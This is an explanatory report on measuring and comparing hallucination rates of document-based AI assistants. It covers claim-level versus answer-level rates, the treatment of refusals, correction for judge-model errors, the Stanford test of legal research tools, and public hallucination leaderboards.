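*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, University of Luxembourg, August 2026) has the fullest recent comparison of the two rates. It covers eight systems that answered 149 English questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and 168 French questions about Luxembourg's civil code. Each system paired one of two search methods, BM25 or a vector search called E5, with one of four language models.

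*Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes the method. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers from the two laws, and a legal expert checked them. Each system retrieved ten passages of 600 tokens per question. A program called RefChecker, which uses GPT-4, then split each system's answer into claims and compared each claim with the reference answer and the passages.

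The table gives the share of claims and the share of answers affected. The figures in parentheses count only contradicted claims.

| System | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% (3.5%) | 29.5% (20.8%) | 17.9% (5.0%) | 45.8% (24.4%) |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% (3.3%) | 20.1% (20.8%) | 16.4% (6.6%) | 41.1% (27.9%) |
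| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% (2.3%) | 30.9% (14.7%) | 4.1% (4.4%) | 15.5% (20.8%) |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% (0.9%) | 20.1% (10.7%) | 1.2% (6.1%) | 8.3% (16.6%) |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% (3.4%) | 48.3% (24.1%) | 11.2% (8.8%) | 32.1% (27.9%) |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% (2.6%) | 21.5% (10.7%) | 4.7% (6.8%) | 13.7% (20.2%) |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% (2.5%) | 20.1% (11.4%) | 3.3% (4.4%) | 9.5% (14.8%) |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% (1.5%) | 36.2% (5.3%) | 4.9% (6.3%) | 22.0% (20.8%) |

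Llama with BM25 hallucinated in 17.9% of its claims about the civil code, but in 45.8% of its answers. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in only 1.5% of its claims about the GDPR, but in 20.1% of its answers, because it made nearly 18 claims per answer. Counting by answer instead of by claim can even reverse a ranking. On the GDPR, GPT-4 with BM25 had a lower claim-level rate than Llama with BM25 but a slightly higher answer-level rate, because its answers were longer.

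The rate also depends on how the claims are averaged. Das and colleagues define the claim-level rate as a share of all claims, but they publish the average of each answer's rate, so an answer with two claims counts as much as one with twenty. Recalculating from their counts of hallucinated claims, with all claims pooled, changes Llama's rate from 17.9% to about 15.0% and GPT-5's from 1.5% to about 1.9%.

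With these pooled rates and the average answer lengths, the independence formula predicts that 63% of Llama's answers and 29% of GPT-5's would contain a hallucination. The actual figures were 45.8% and 20.1%, so both predictions were too high by roughly two-fifths. The formula helps show why the pooled rate differs from the share of answers with a hallucination, but it is too inaccurate to convert one into the other.

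The 17.9% rate also depends on the definition of hallucination. Das and colleagues count a claim as a hallucination only if it is missing from both the reference answer and the retrieved passages. They found that the retrieved passages alone supported 76.1% of the same system's claims, so counting the rest as hallucinations gives a rate of 23.9%.

The contradiction-only rates, which Das and colleagues call "strict", are much less reliable. In half of the systems tested on the civil code, more answers had a contradicted claim than had any hallucination. This would be impossible if both rates used the same reference text. Some claims probably agreed with a retrieved passage but conflicted with the reference answer. RefChecker is also bad at recognizing contradictions. When the researchers compared its labels with an expert's, it had found 1 of the 7 contradicted claims about the GDPR and 8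 of the 24 about the civil code, and most of the claims it had labeled as contradicted were not.

### False premises and expert-written questions

Some questions contained a mistaken assumption. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it does not. The benchmark has only 8 such questions about the GDPR and 5 about the civil code. Mixtral with BM25 hallucinated in all five of its civil-code answers, and GPT-5 with BM25 in none. Five answers are too few to measure either rate precisely. The Wilson interval for none out of five runs from 0% to 43%.

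To check their results, Das and colleagues had another legal expert write 142 new questions, half about each law, and tested six of the systems on them. The new set has far more false premises, including 26 about the GDPR. The table gives the answer-level rates.

| System | GDPR, all | GDPR, false premise | Civil code, all | Civil code, false premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 53.9% | 40.8% | 41.9% |
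| BM25 + GPT-4 | 18.3% | 23.1% | 9.9% | 9.7% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 22.5% | 30.8% | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 30.8% | 33.8% | 54.8% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 4.2% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 6.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 18.3% | 23.1% | 25.4% | 38.7% |

Questions with false premises were the hardest type for every system on the GDPR, although sometimes by a small margin. On the civil code, they were the hardest for only two of the six systems.

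Das and colleagues conclude that the benchmark's main patterns also hold for the new questions. The Llama systems remained the weakest overall, but the benchmark's best system did not stay the best. GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated in 8.3% of civil-code answers on the benchmark and 33.8% on the new questions, level with a Llama system. The Wilson intervals for those two figures are 5% to 14% and 24% to 45%, so chance in the selection of questions is not a plausible explanation. The expert wrote a different kind of question. An interval accounts only for chance in selecting among similar questions, so a company can't rely on it if its employees ask other kinds.

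The rate can depend just as much on who is asking. Llama with BM25 hallucinated in 26.2% of answers to civil-code questions framed for legal experts and in 80.0% of those framed for ordinary citizens. But GPT-5 with BM25 hallucinated more often on the expert questions (11.7%) than on the citizen questions (2.9%).

All four language models are well behind current ones, so their absolute rates do little to help someone choose a system today. The gap between the claim-level and answer-level rates follows from arithmetic, so it will appear with any model that gives long answers.

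### Where the refusals go

So far the assistant has answered every question. Now suppose it receives 1,000 questions, declines 150 and answers 850, and 153 of those answers contain a hallucination. The hallucination rate is 153/1,000 = 15.3% of questions, or 153/850 = 18% of answers.

The rate per answer (18%) is more relevant to an employee who has just received an answer, while a manager who wants to estimate how many bad answers next month's questions will produce needs the rate per question (15.3%). But the rate per question is easier to lower without improving the answers. If the assistant declined another 100 questions at random, the rate per question would fall to 13.5%, while the rate per answer would stay at 18%.

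Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, uses another denominator in a test of what models know without documents. It calculates the hallucination rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, including refusals. If the other 697 answers in the example were all correct, this rate would be 153/303, or 50.5%. It measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer. A reader who mistook it for the share of answers that are wrong would be badly misled.

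Refusals can account for most of the difference between two models' hallucination rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of memory, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave a sound response to 38.8% of the questions. Llama's hallucination rate was lower, at 30.0% against Gemma's 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer nearly a third of the questions while Gemma declined almost none.

The clearest practice is to divide by the number of answers given and report refusals next to the rate, as *Beyond Component Strength* (2025) does for a retrieval system. *CiteGuard-RAG* (2026), which tests a system for housing law, also separates justified refusals from unjustified ones. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 questions were unanswerable, and the assistant declined 110 of them. Its fabrication rate on those questions is 10/120, or 8.3%. Its other 40 refusals were unjustified, a rate of 4.5% across the 880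 answerable questions.

The evaluator also needs a rule for recognizing a refusal. The classifier in *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) failed to count replies with the phrase "the provided excerpt does not contain" as refusals. Software that looks for fixed phrases will miss refusals worded in ways its developers didn't think of, and will count them as answers.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a judge model did the checking, the 18% is the share of answers that it flagged, and some of its verdicts will be wrong. The size of the error depends on the judge's recall, which statisticians call sensitivity, and on its specificity, the share of sound answers that it leaves alone. The flagged answers are a mixture of real hallucinations and false alarms:

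observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 for correcting the results of medical screening tests:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The same observed 18% can correspond to very different true rates:

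| Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.08 / 0.70 | 11.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.15 / 0.57 | 26.3% |

With the first judge, 1,000 answers would include 114 with hallucinations, and it would catch 91 of them. It would also flag 89 of the 886 sound answers, so about half of its 180 flags would be false alarms. The second judge raises few false alarms but misses two in five hallucinations.

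Real judges differed by this much when Cho and colleagues tested detectors on their Korean financial dialogues. GPT-5 had a sensitivity of 0.775 and a specificity of 0.891 (calculated from their results). If it flagged 18% of responses, the true rate would be 10.7%. For Qwen3 32B, with a sensitivity of 0.614 and a specificity of 0.936, the true rate would be 21.0%. GPT-4o flagged 35% of the sound responses, so the formula would give a negative rate for the same 18%.

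A negative result means the observed rate is lower than the judge's false alarms alone should have produced, so the estimated specificity must be wrong for this set of answers. This often happens when specificity is estimated from very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend items missing from a catalogue, the specificity for films was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero, which avoids a negative rate but doesn't improve the estimate.

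The correction is also useless if the judge flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge reported a rate of 0% for a batch of conversations with a transaction agent. That result puts no limit on the true rate until people have labelled some of the conversations.

### The margin of error after correction

The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine all the sources of error. In a simplified form of their interval, the variance of the corrected rate is

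[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged answers, t is the corrected rate, a is the judge's sensitivity and b is its specificity. People have labelled m₁ answers as hallucinated and m₀ as sound. A weak judge makes the denominator small, which makes the variance large.

Suppose the judge flags 153 of the 850 answers, and people label another 200 answers chosen at random from the same log. They find hallucinations in 20 of the 200. The judge flagged 16 of those 20 and 18 of the 180 sound answers, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.90. The corrected rate is therefore 11.4%. The full interval from Lee and colleagues, which includes small-sample adjustments, runs from about 4% to 20%. Running the judge on a million more answers would still leave a margin of more than 6 points either way, because most of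 the uncertainty now comes from the human labels.

The company could also have estimated the rate from the human labels alone. Of the 200 human-labeled answers, 20 were hallucinated, which is 10%, with a Wilson interval from 6.6% to 14.9%. This interval is much narrower than the one for the corrected rate, so the company would have done better to ignore the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out how accurate a judge must be for the corrected rate to be more precise than a rate based on the human labels alone. If the true rate is 10%, the judge needs a sensitivity and specificity of at least about 93% each. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. The much weaker GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

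A method called PPI++ makes better use of a mediocre judge. It starts from the human rate and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's rates on the two samples:

estimate = human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the main sample − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

The weight λ is smaller for a weaker judge. In the example, λ is about 0.43. The judge flagged 18% of the main sample and 17% of the labelled sample, so the estimate is 10% + 0.43 × 1% = 10.4%. If the judge were no better than chance, λ would be zero and the estimate would use only the human labels.

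PPI++ requires labels from answers like those in the main sample. The Rogan–Gladen correction is better suited to older labels. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid if the true rate has changed, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not. But those can change when the judge assesses a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme example from biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge distinguished right from wrong answers fairly well for Qwen, but barely better than chance for Gemma.

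A company that changes the model behind its assistant should therefore label some of the new model's answers before it compares the two rates. In Fiedler's example, PPI++ with separate labels for each model identified the better model but overestimated the difference.

### An estimate from a working chatbot

Most of the figures so far come from tests built by researchers. Cho and colleagues also give a rate for the working financial chatbot whose hallucinations they sorted by type, and they reached it in two stages. Human assessors read 2,265 of its responses and flagged 960 as errors. These included hallucinations but also mishandled attempts to manipulate the chatbot, answers that needed trimming and answers based on outdated documents. Financial experts then inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, or 51.6%. Applying that share to all 960 gives

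960 × 0.516 / 2,265 = 21.9%

The estimate assumes that the 434 inspected responses were typical of all 960 errors. Cho and colleagues do not describe how the 434 were chosen. If the experts looked at the most suspicious ones first, 21.9% is too high. The 224 confirmed cases make up 9.9% of the 2,265 responses, so the rate can't be lower than that unless the experts were wrong. If all 526 uninspected errors were hallucinations, the rate would be 33.1%.

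It also assumes that the 1,305 responses nobody flagged were free of hallucinations. This is probably false, given how many errors careful annotators have missed in other studies. If 5% of those responses contained a hallucination, the rate would rise to 24.8%.

Sampling error is a smaller concern: it would be about 2 percentage points either way if the inspected responses were selected at random. Leaving out the 11 unjustified refusals would lower the estimate to 20.8%.

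Even so, this evidence is valuable because the questions came from real use and people made the judgements. The rate is probably around a fifth of responses, but this applies to one chatbot, whose underlying model Cho and colleagues do not name.

### What to report with a rate

Miller asks evaluators to publish the number of questions, the number of groups they fall into and the standard error. For judge-based rates, Fiedler adds the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the correction method and the sources of uncertainty that the interval covers. A report on document question answering should also include a definition of hallucination, the unit used for the rate and the number of refusals. The table shows a complete report for the 1,000-question example.

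| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | Any claim that the retrieved context contradicts or does not support |
| Unit | Answers with at least one hallucination |
| Questions | 1,000 from the March log, about 900 documents; 120 unanswerable |
| Refusals | 150, of which 110 justified and 40 unjustified |
| Raw result | Judge flagged 153 of 850 answers (18.0%) |
| System tested | Model and version, prompt, search settings and date |
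| Judge | Model and version, and the full prompt |
| Judge's accuracy | Against 200 human-labelled answers: sensitivity 16/20, specificity 162/180 |
| Corrected rate | 11.4% by Rogan–Gladen; 95% interval 4% to 20%, covering both samples |
| Human labels alone | 20 of 200 (10.0%); 95% interval 6.6% to 14.9% |

Fiedler warns against choosing the method that gives the most favourable number. With these results, the company could fairly say that about one answer in ten contains a hallucination, and that the true rate could well be one in seven. It could not report the 18% on the judge's dashboard as its measured hallucination rate.

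## Comparing published hallucination rates

Three published figures are close to 18%, but they measure different things. In their Luxembourg legal study, Das and colleagues found that 17.9% of one system's claims about the civil code were hallucinations. In one of Roig's RIKER tests, the model GLM 4.7 invented answers to 17.6% of the unanswerable questions. In a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, two of the commercial legal research tools tested gave false or misleading responses to about one query in six.

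Suppose a company's own test finds hallucinations in 18% of its assistant's answers. The matching figure from the Luxembourg study is 45.8%, the share of the system's answers that contained a hallucination. The study's 17.9% is a share of claims. The RIKER figure covers only unanswerable questions. If those make up 12% of what employees ask, a fabrication rate of 17.6% adds only about two percentage points to the overall rate. The figure for the legal tools does count whole responses, but it comes from deliberately hard questions about US law and from products as they were in spring 2024.

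### The Stanford test of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 both began to sell assistants that search a legal database and answer with citations. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Mike Dahn, the head of product management at Westlaw, said in an interview that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Neither company published measurements to support these claims.

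Magesh and colleagues put together 202 questions and registered them publicly before running any, so they couldn't pick the ones the tools got wrong.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Should a court dismiss a wrongful death suit against an airline after a crash? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Must employers in one group of states accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard? |
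| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a given case? |

The researchers pasted the questions into Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and into Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. Legal experts scored every response by hand. Another scorer, given only the written criteria, rescored 48 responses and agreed with the original label on 85.4% of them, a kappa of 0.77. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

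The last column below is calculated from the others. It shows the share of hallucinations once the incomplete responses are left out.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without the incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 17% | At least 45% |

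Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both have a hallucination rate of about one in six, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate is that low because it gave incomplete responses to most of the questions. When it gave a full answer, it was wrong more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI.

With 202 questions, the 95% Wilson interval is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 40% for Westlaw, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Answer length may explain some of it, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI wrote 350-word answers with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26%. That increase is roughly half of the gap, but it is probably an overestimate because it assumes that errors occur independently.

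The errors were often hard to spot. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided. The link to the case worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in LexisNexis's narrow sense.

### The vendors' objections

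The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main research tool. Ask Practical Law AI searches a library of how-to guides, templates and articles, not cases and statutes. Critics called the comparison unfair, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). One question was why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court's decision on same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI didn't point this out. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which corrected the mistake.

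Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for work it wasn't meant to do. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked three times for access to Westlaw's tool without getting it. The company then gave them access. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on a third of the questions, but it answered more than twice as many accurately as Ask Practical Law AI did.

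Dahn responded to the new results in a post for Thomson Reuters. The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions and found it about 90% accurate. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford questions included kinds that customers rarely or never ask. LexisNexis had made a similar complaint about the first version of the study. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it said its own analysis suggested a much lower hallucination rate, and that an upgrade in late April had dealt with many of the problems.

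The vendors are right that 17% and 33% aren't estimates for everyday use, as Magesh and colleagues concede. They chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem, as the marketing implied, and only the vendors know what lawyers actually ask. But odd questions can't be the main explanation for the high rates, because the tools were most accurate on the most artificial questions, those with false premises, and the rates were high on ordinary research questions too. The vendors' own figures don't establish the everyday rate either. Dahn's post doesn't include the questions or define accuracy, and the LexisNexis statement contains no number at all. Even Lambert, who had criticized the choice of product, told Artificial Lawyer that both vendors had over-promised.

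### Later tests of legal tools

Das and colleagues still cited the one-in-six figure in August 2026, more than two years after the test. The products have changed a good deal since the test. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the test included neither Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel that Thomson Reuters released in August 2025.

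Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, independently tested other products in July 2025. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that the legal tools Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search scored 80%, and human lawyers scored 69%. Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because an answer can also lose marks by leaving something out. The lawyers' score, for example, does not mean that they hallucinated 31% of the time. LLRX comes close to doing this subtraction when it concludes that the best legal tools hallucinate 15% to 25% of the time.

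The same review describes a randomized trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, handed in work with about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview without retrieval introduced more. This is encouraging for retrieval, but the trial counted hallucinations in finished work, after students could catch the tool's mistakes. The rate in the raw answers could have been considerably higher.

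### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard is the best-known source of hallucination rates for individual language models. It uses the HHEM detector to score summaries of articles, not answers to questions. No summary may exceed a fifth of its article's length.

The task differs from document question answering. There is no search, so a missed amendment can't cause an error. No question has a false premise or lacks an answer in the text. The output can also be much longer. The longest articles have 32,000 tokens, which allows a summary of 6,400 tokens, or almost 5,000 words, while an employee who asks about a notice period needs a sentence or two.

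In late 2025 Vectara replaced the test articles because the leading models' scores on the old set had become too close together to tell the models apart. The new set has over 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, in ten fields including law, medicine and finance. About half are fairly simple, such as a news feature on panic attacks. The rest are harder, such as a reference manual explaining how a chip's pins determine how it starts up. Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it difficult for developers to train a model on them.

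Vectara then retested many of the same models on longer, more complex articles, and their rates came out much higher. Vectara found that both length and complexity raise the rate, so a figure from the old leaderboard can't be compared with one from the new leaderboard, even for the same model.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 all had rates above 10%. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

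With so many articles, sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, but the detector's mistakes could easily be larger. If it wrongly flagged 3% of sound summaries, a model that never hallucinated would still have a measured rate of 3%, almost the same as the leader's. Small differences near the top of the table therefore mean very little. The gap between 3.3% and 13.6% is harder to explain by detector mistakes.

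### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

The models above 10% are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It is odd that more capable models do worse at something as basic as sticking to a text, and there are several possible explanations.

A reasoning model may draw conclusions that the article doesn't state. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, so this would break the instructions even when the conclusion is sound. The detector may also mistake a correct inference for an invention, in which case the models' rates are too high. Or reasoning models may write longer summaries. Vectara lists each model's average summary length, which is useful to check alongside the rate when comparing models.

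Vectara's results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, because Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite differ in size, generation and training as well as in how much they reason. A proper test would run the same model on the same articles with reasoning on and off, keep the summaries the same length, and have people read those the detector flagged.

Until someone does this, it would be rash to choose a weaker model for a contract assistant because it ranks well on the leaderboard. Contract questions often need inference. To say what the company will pay during the notice period, for example, the assistant has to combine the amendment with the price list, which a model that never goes beyond the wording of a single passage can't do.

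Vectara also has a commercial interest in high hallucination rates. It sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and the post that announced the new leaderboard ends by offering both. There is no sign that Vectara has skewed the figures, but outsiders can't check them by relabeling the summaries because the articles are private.

A second leaderboard may be more useful to a company because it covers answers to questions as well as summaries. Tamber and colleagues built it on FaithJudge while at Vectara.

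### Scores for answers from supplied documents

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, comes closer to what a company's assistant does. Each of its 1,719 examples has a document of up to 32,000 tokens, an instruction to use only that document, and a user's request, such as to answer a question or summarise the document. Judge models from three companies first decide whether a response addresses the request, and then whether the document supports everything in the response. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one judge favouring its own developer's models.

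Subtracting this test's success score from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate, because a response fails if it contains an unsupported claim or if it dodges the request. The second rule stops a model from scoring well with short, evasive answers. Two models with the same score may therefore fail for different reasons, one by inventing things and the other by being unhelpful. Like Vectara's test, this one has no search step.

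Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists a newer legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, among the company's other evaluations. AI agents carry out 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria. The work is also checked against the source documents and gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. That rule is sensible for a contract, where one invented fee can outweigh four correct statements. But the score again combines hallucinations with every other kind of failure.

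### Tests without documents

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test, so the model gets no documents and has to answer from memory. The questions cover business, law, health, the humanities, science and software. Its designers wanted to discourage guessing, so the main measure is the net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A refusal neither raises nor lowers the score. The paper *AA-Omniscience* (2025) presents this scoring as a remedy for the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues described.

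The published "hallucination rate" is a separate figure:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

In the current table, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Since 21% of its responses were not correct, its hallucination rate by this formula is about 12/21, or 57%.

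The lowest rate in the table is 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium setting. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. According to the formula, at least nine in ten of the questions it failed to answer correctly ended in a refusal or a partial answer. This is a virtue, but it also shows that a model can have a very low rate without knowing much.

This rate can't be compared with one for document question answering, partly because of the denominator and partly because the test supplies no document. Without a document to check claims against, the test measures correctness rather than faithfulness. A model could do badly because it never learned some fact about tax law, which wouldn't matter if it were given the relevant passage. It could also do well and still invent a plausible exit fee when summarizing a contract. A model that admits ignorance on this test may well do so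 when answering from documents, but a company would have to test that on its own documents.

Older figures for legal AI need the same caution. LLRX cites a large study of closed-book legal questions in which GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time. In the Stanford test, GPT-4 also worked without documents, was told not to hedge, and hallucinated 43% of the time. The studies used different questions and versions of the model, and neither figure applies to an assistant that has the contract in its prompt.

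Progress on closed-book tests has been fast. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to answer its difficult questions incorrectly than correctly. A year later, the leading model gives more than six correct answers for every wrong one. In October 2026, the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the published scores understate the improvement.

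### The figures side by side

A company should check that its own rate and a published one match in every column of the table below before comparing them. None of the rates in the table is directly comparable with an answer-level rate measured on a company's own contracts. The closest are the Stanford results and the answer-level rates from Luxembourg, which both come from questions about law.

| Source and figure | Task | Unit | Question mix | Judge | Refusals | Date |
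|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues: 17.9% for Llama 3.1 8B with BM25 | Answer from retrieved passages of the civil code | Claims, averaged over answers | 168 questions, 5 with false premises | RefChecker, using GPT-4 | Stay in the total | August 2026 |
| Roig: 17.6% for GLM 4.7 | Answer from invented business documents | Unanswerable questions | All unanswerable | Program with an answer key | The right response | March 2026 |
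| Magesh and colleagues: 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw | Research US law with the product's own search | Responses | 202 hard questions, 22 with false premises | Legal experts | Incomplete, but stay in the total | March to May 2024 |
| Vectara: 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro | Summarize a supplied article | Summaries | No questions | HHEM | Left out, with a separate answer rate | Late 2025 |
| Google DeepMind: FACTS Grounding score | Respond to a request using a supplied document | Responses that succeed | Questions, summaries and rewriting | Three judge models | Fail if they don't address the request | December 2024 |
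| Artificial Analysis: 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon | Answer from memory | Responses that aren't correct | Difficult factual questions | Grading as correct, partial or incorrect | In the denominator, so they lower the rate | Late 2026 |

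## Finding out why an answer was unsupported

A hallucination rate shows how often an assistant fails but little about what to fix. The invented exit fee might come from a badly scanned file, a poor search or something the model learned in training, and each needs a different fix. An evaluator can often tell which it was by asking the question again with one thing changed at a time.

### Tracing one answer

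The evaluator begins with the saved prompt and runs it, say, 20 times on the same model with the same settings. The model picks tokens partly by chance, so a single rerun proves little. The number of runs in which the bad claim returns is the baseline for five tests:

1. Look for the claim in the retrieved passages, then in the original files. If the files contain the evidence and the passages don't, then parsing, splitting or the search lost it.
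2. Add the right passage to the prompt by hand and ask again. If the answer is now correct, the model can use the evidence and the fault lies in an earlier step. If the answer is still wrong, a better search won't help.
3. Take that passage out and leave everything else in place. The assistant should now respond that the information is missing. If it gives a specific answer anyway, it is guessing or remembering.
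4. Ask the question with no documents at all. Any details that come back must be guesses or memories from training.
5. Put the passages in a different order, or keep only the relevant ones. If the error disappears, the model had the evidence but failed to use it among the other text. Length alone can do this, since fabrication rose with context length in Roig's tests.

Tests 3 and 4 are easy to misread. The model may still make a claim after its passage is removed because another passage repeats the same fact. If the model suggests 60 days' notice when given no documents, that is weak evidence that the answer came from memory, because 60 days is a common notice period.

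### The exit fee

Suppose the evaluator searches all three supplier files and finds no exit fee. Then the system's search missed nothing, and there is no correct passage to add, but the evaluator can still write one for a test copy of the contract. The counts below are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

| Change to the prompt | Runs with an exit fee, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| Whole master agreement added | 13 |
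| Passages in reverse order | 15 |
| Price list removed | 5 |
| No documents | 12 |
| "No fee is payable on termination" added to the termination clause | 0 |

Differences of one or two runs mean nothing here, and even a fall from 14 to 10 could be chance. The fall from 14 to 5 is more convincing, and suggests that the list of monthly charges prompts the model to write about a fee. The 12 runs without documents suggest that the model learned from other contracts what such a fee looks like. But the fee disappears once the contract addresses the point, so the model is adding a detail the contract leaves out rather than contradicting what it says.

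The company can't add that sentence to its real contracts, but it can adjust the search so that questions about notice no longer return the price list. It can also instruct the model to list only the conditions that the passages state. Rerunning the prompt 20 times would show whether either change worked.

The diagnosis would be different if page 30 of the master agreement did impose the fee. Test 1 would show that the clause was in the file but not in the passages, so the company would need to fix the search.

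### Separating search errors from writing errors

Tracing by hand is too slow for hundreds of answers. *RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that sorts errors automatically. It needs the question, the retrieved passages, the assistant's answer and a correct reference answer. A language model splits both answers into claims and checks where each claim appears.

| Where the claim appears | Measure it affects | Likely fault |
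|---|---|---|
| Reference answer, but not the passages | Lowers claim recall | The search missed it |
| Reference answer and passages, but not the assistant's answer | Lowers context utilization | The model overlooked it |
| Assistant's answer and passages, but not the reference answer | Raises noise sensitivity | The model used irrelevant or misleading text |
| Both answers, but not the passages | Raises self-knowledge | The search missed it and the model supplied it from training |
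| Assistant's answer only | Raises hallucination | The model invented it |

RAGChecker would count the invented exit fee as hallucination and an outdated "90 days" as noise. If the fee were on page 30, it would count as self-knowledge and would also lower claim recall, which suggests the search was at fault. The strict rule also counts self-knowledge as hallucination, so RAGChecker's category is narrower.

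Ru and colleagues ran eight systems on 4,162 questions in ten subjects. When GPT-4 used BM25, the word-matching search, 39% of its claims were incorrect on average. Only 8.7% had no basis in any passage, while 26.2% came from passages that also contained something relevant. "Incorrect" here means missing from the reference answer, so true details that nobody asked for count too.

The main drawback is that every question needs a reference answer, so RAGChecker suits a fixed test set better than a live log.

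### Evidence lost before the model answers

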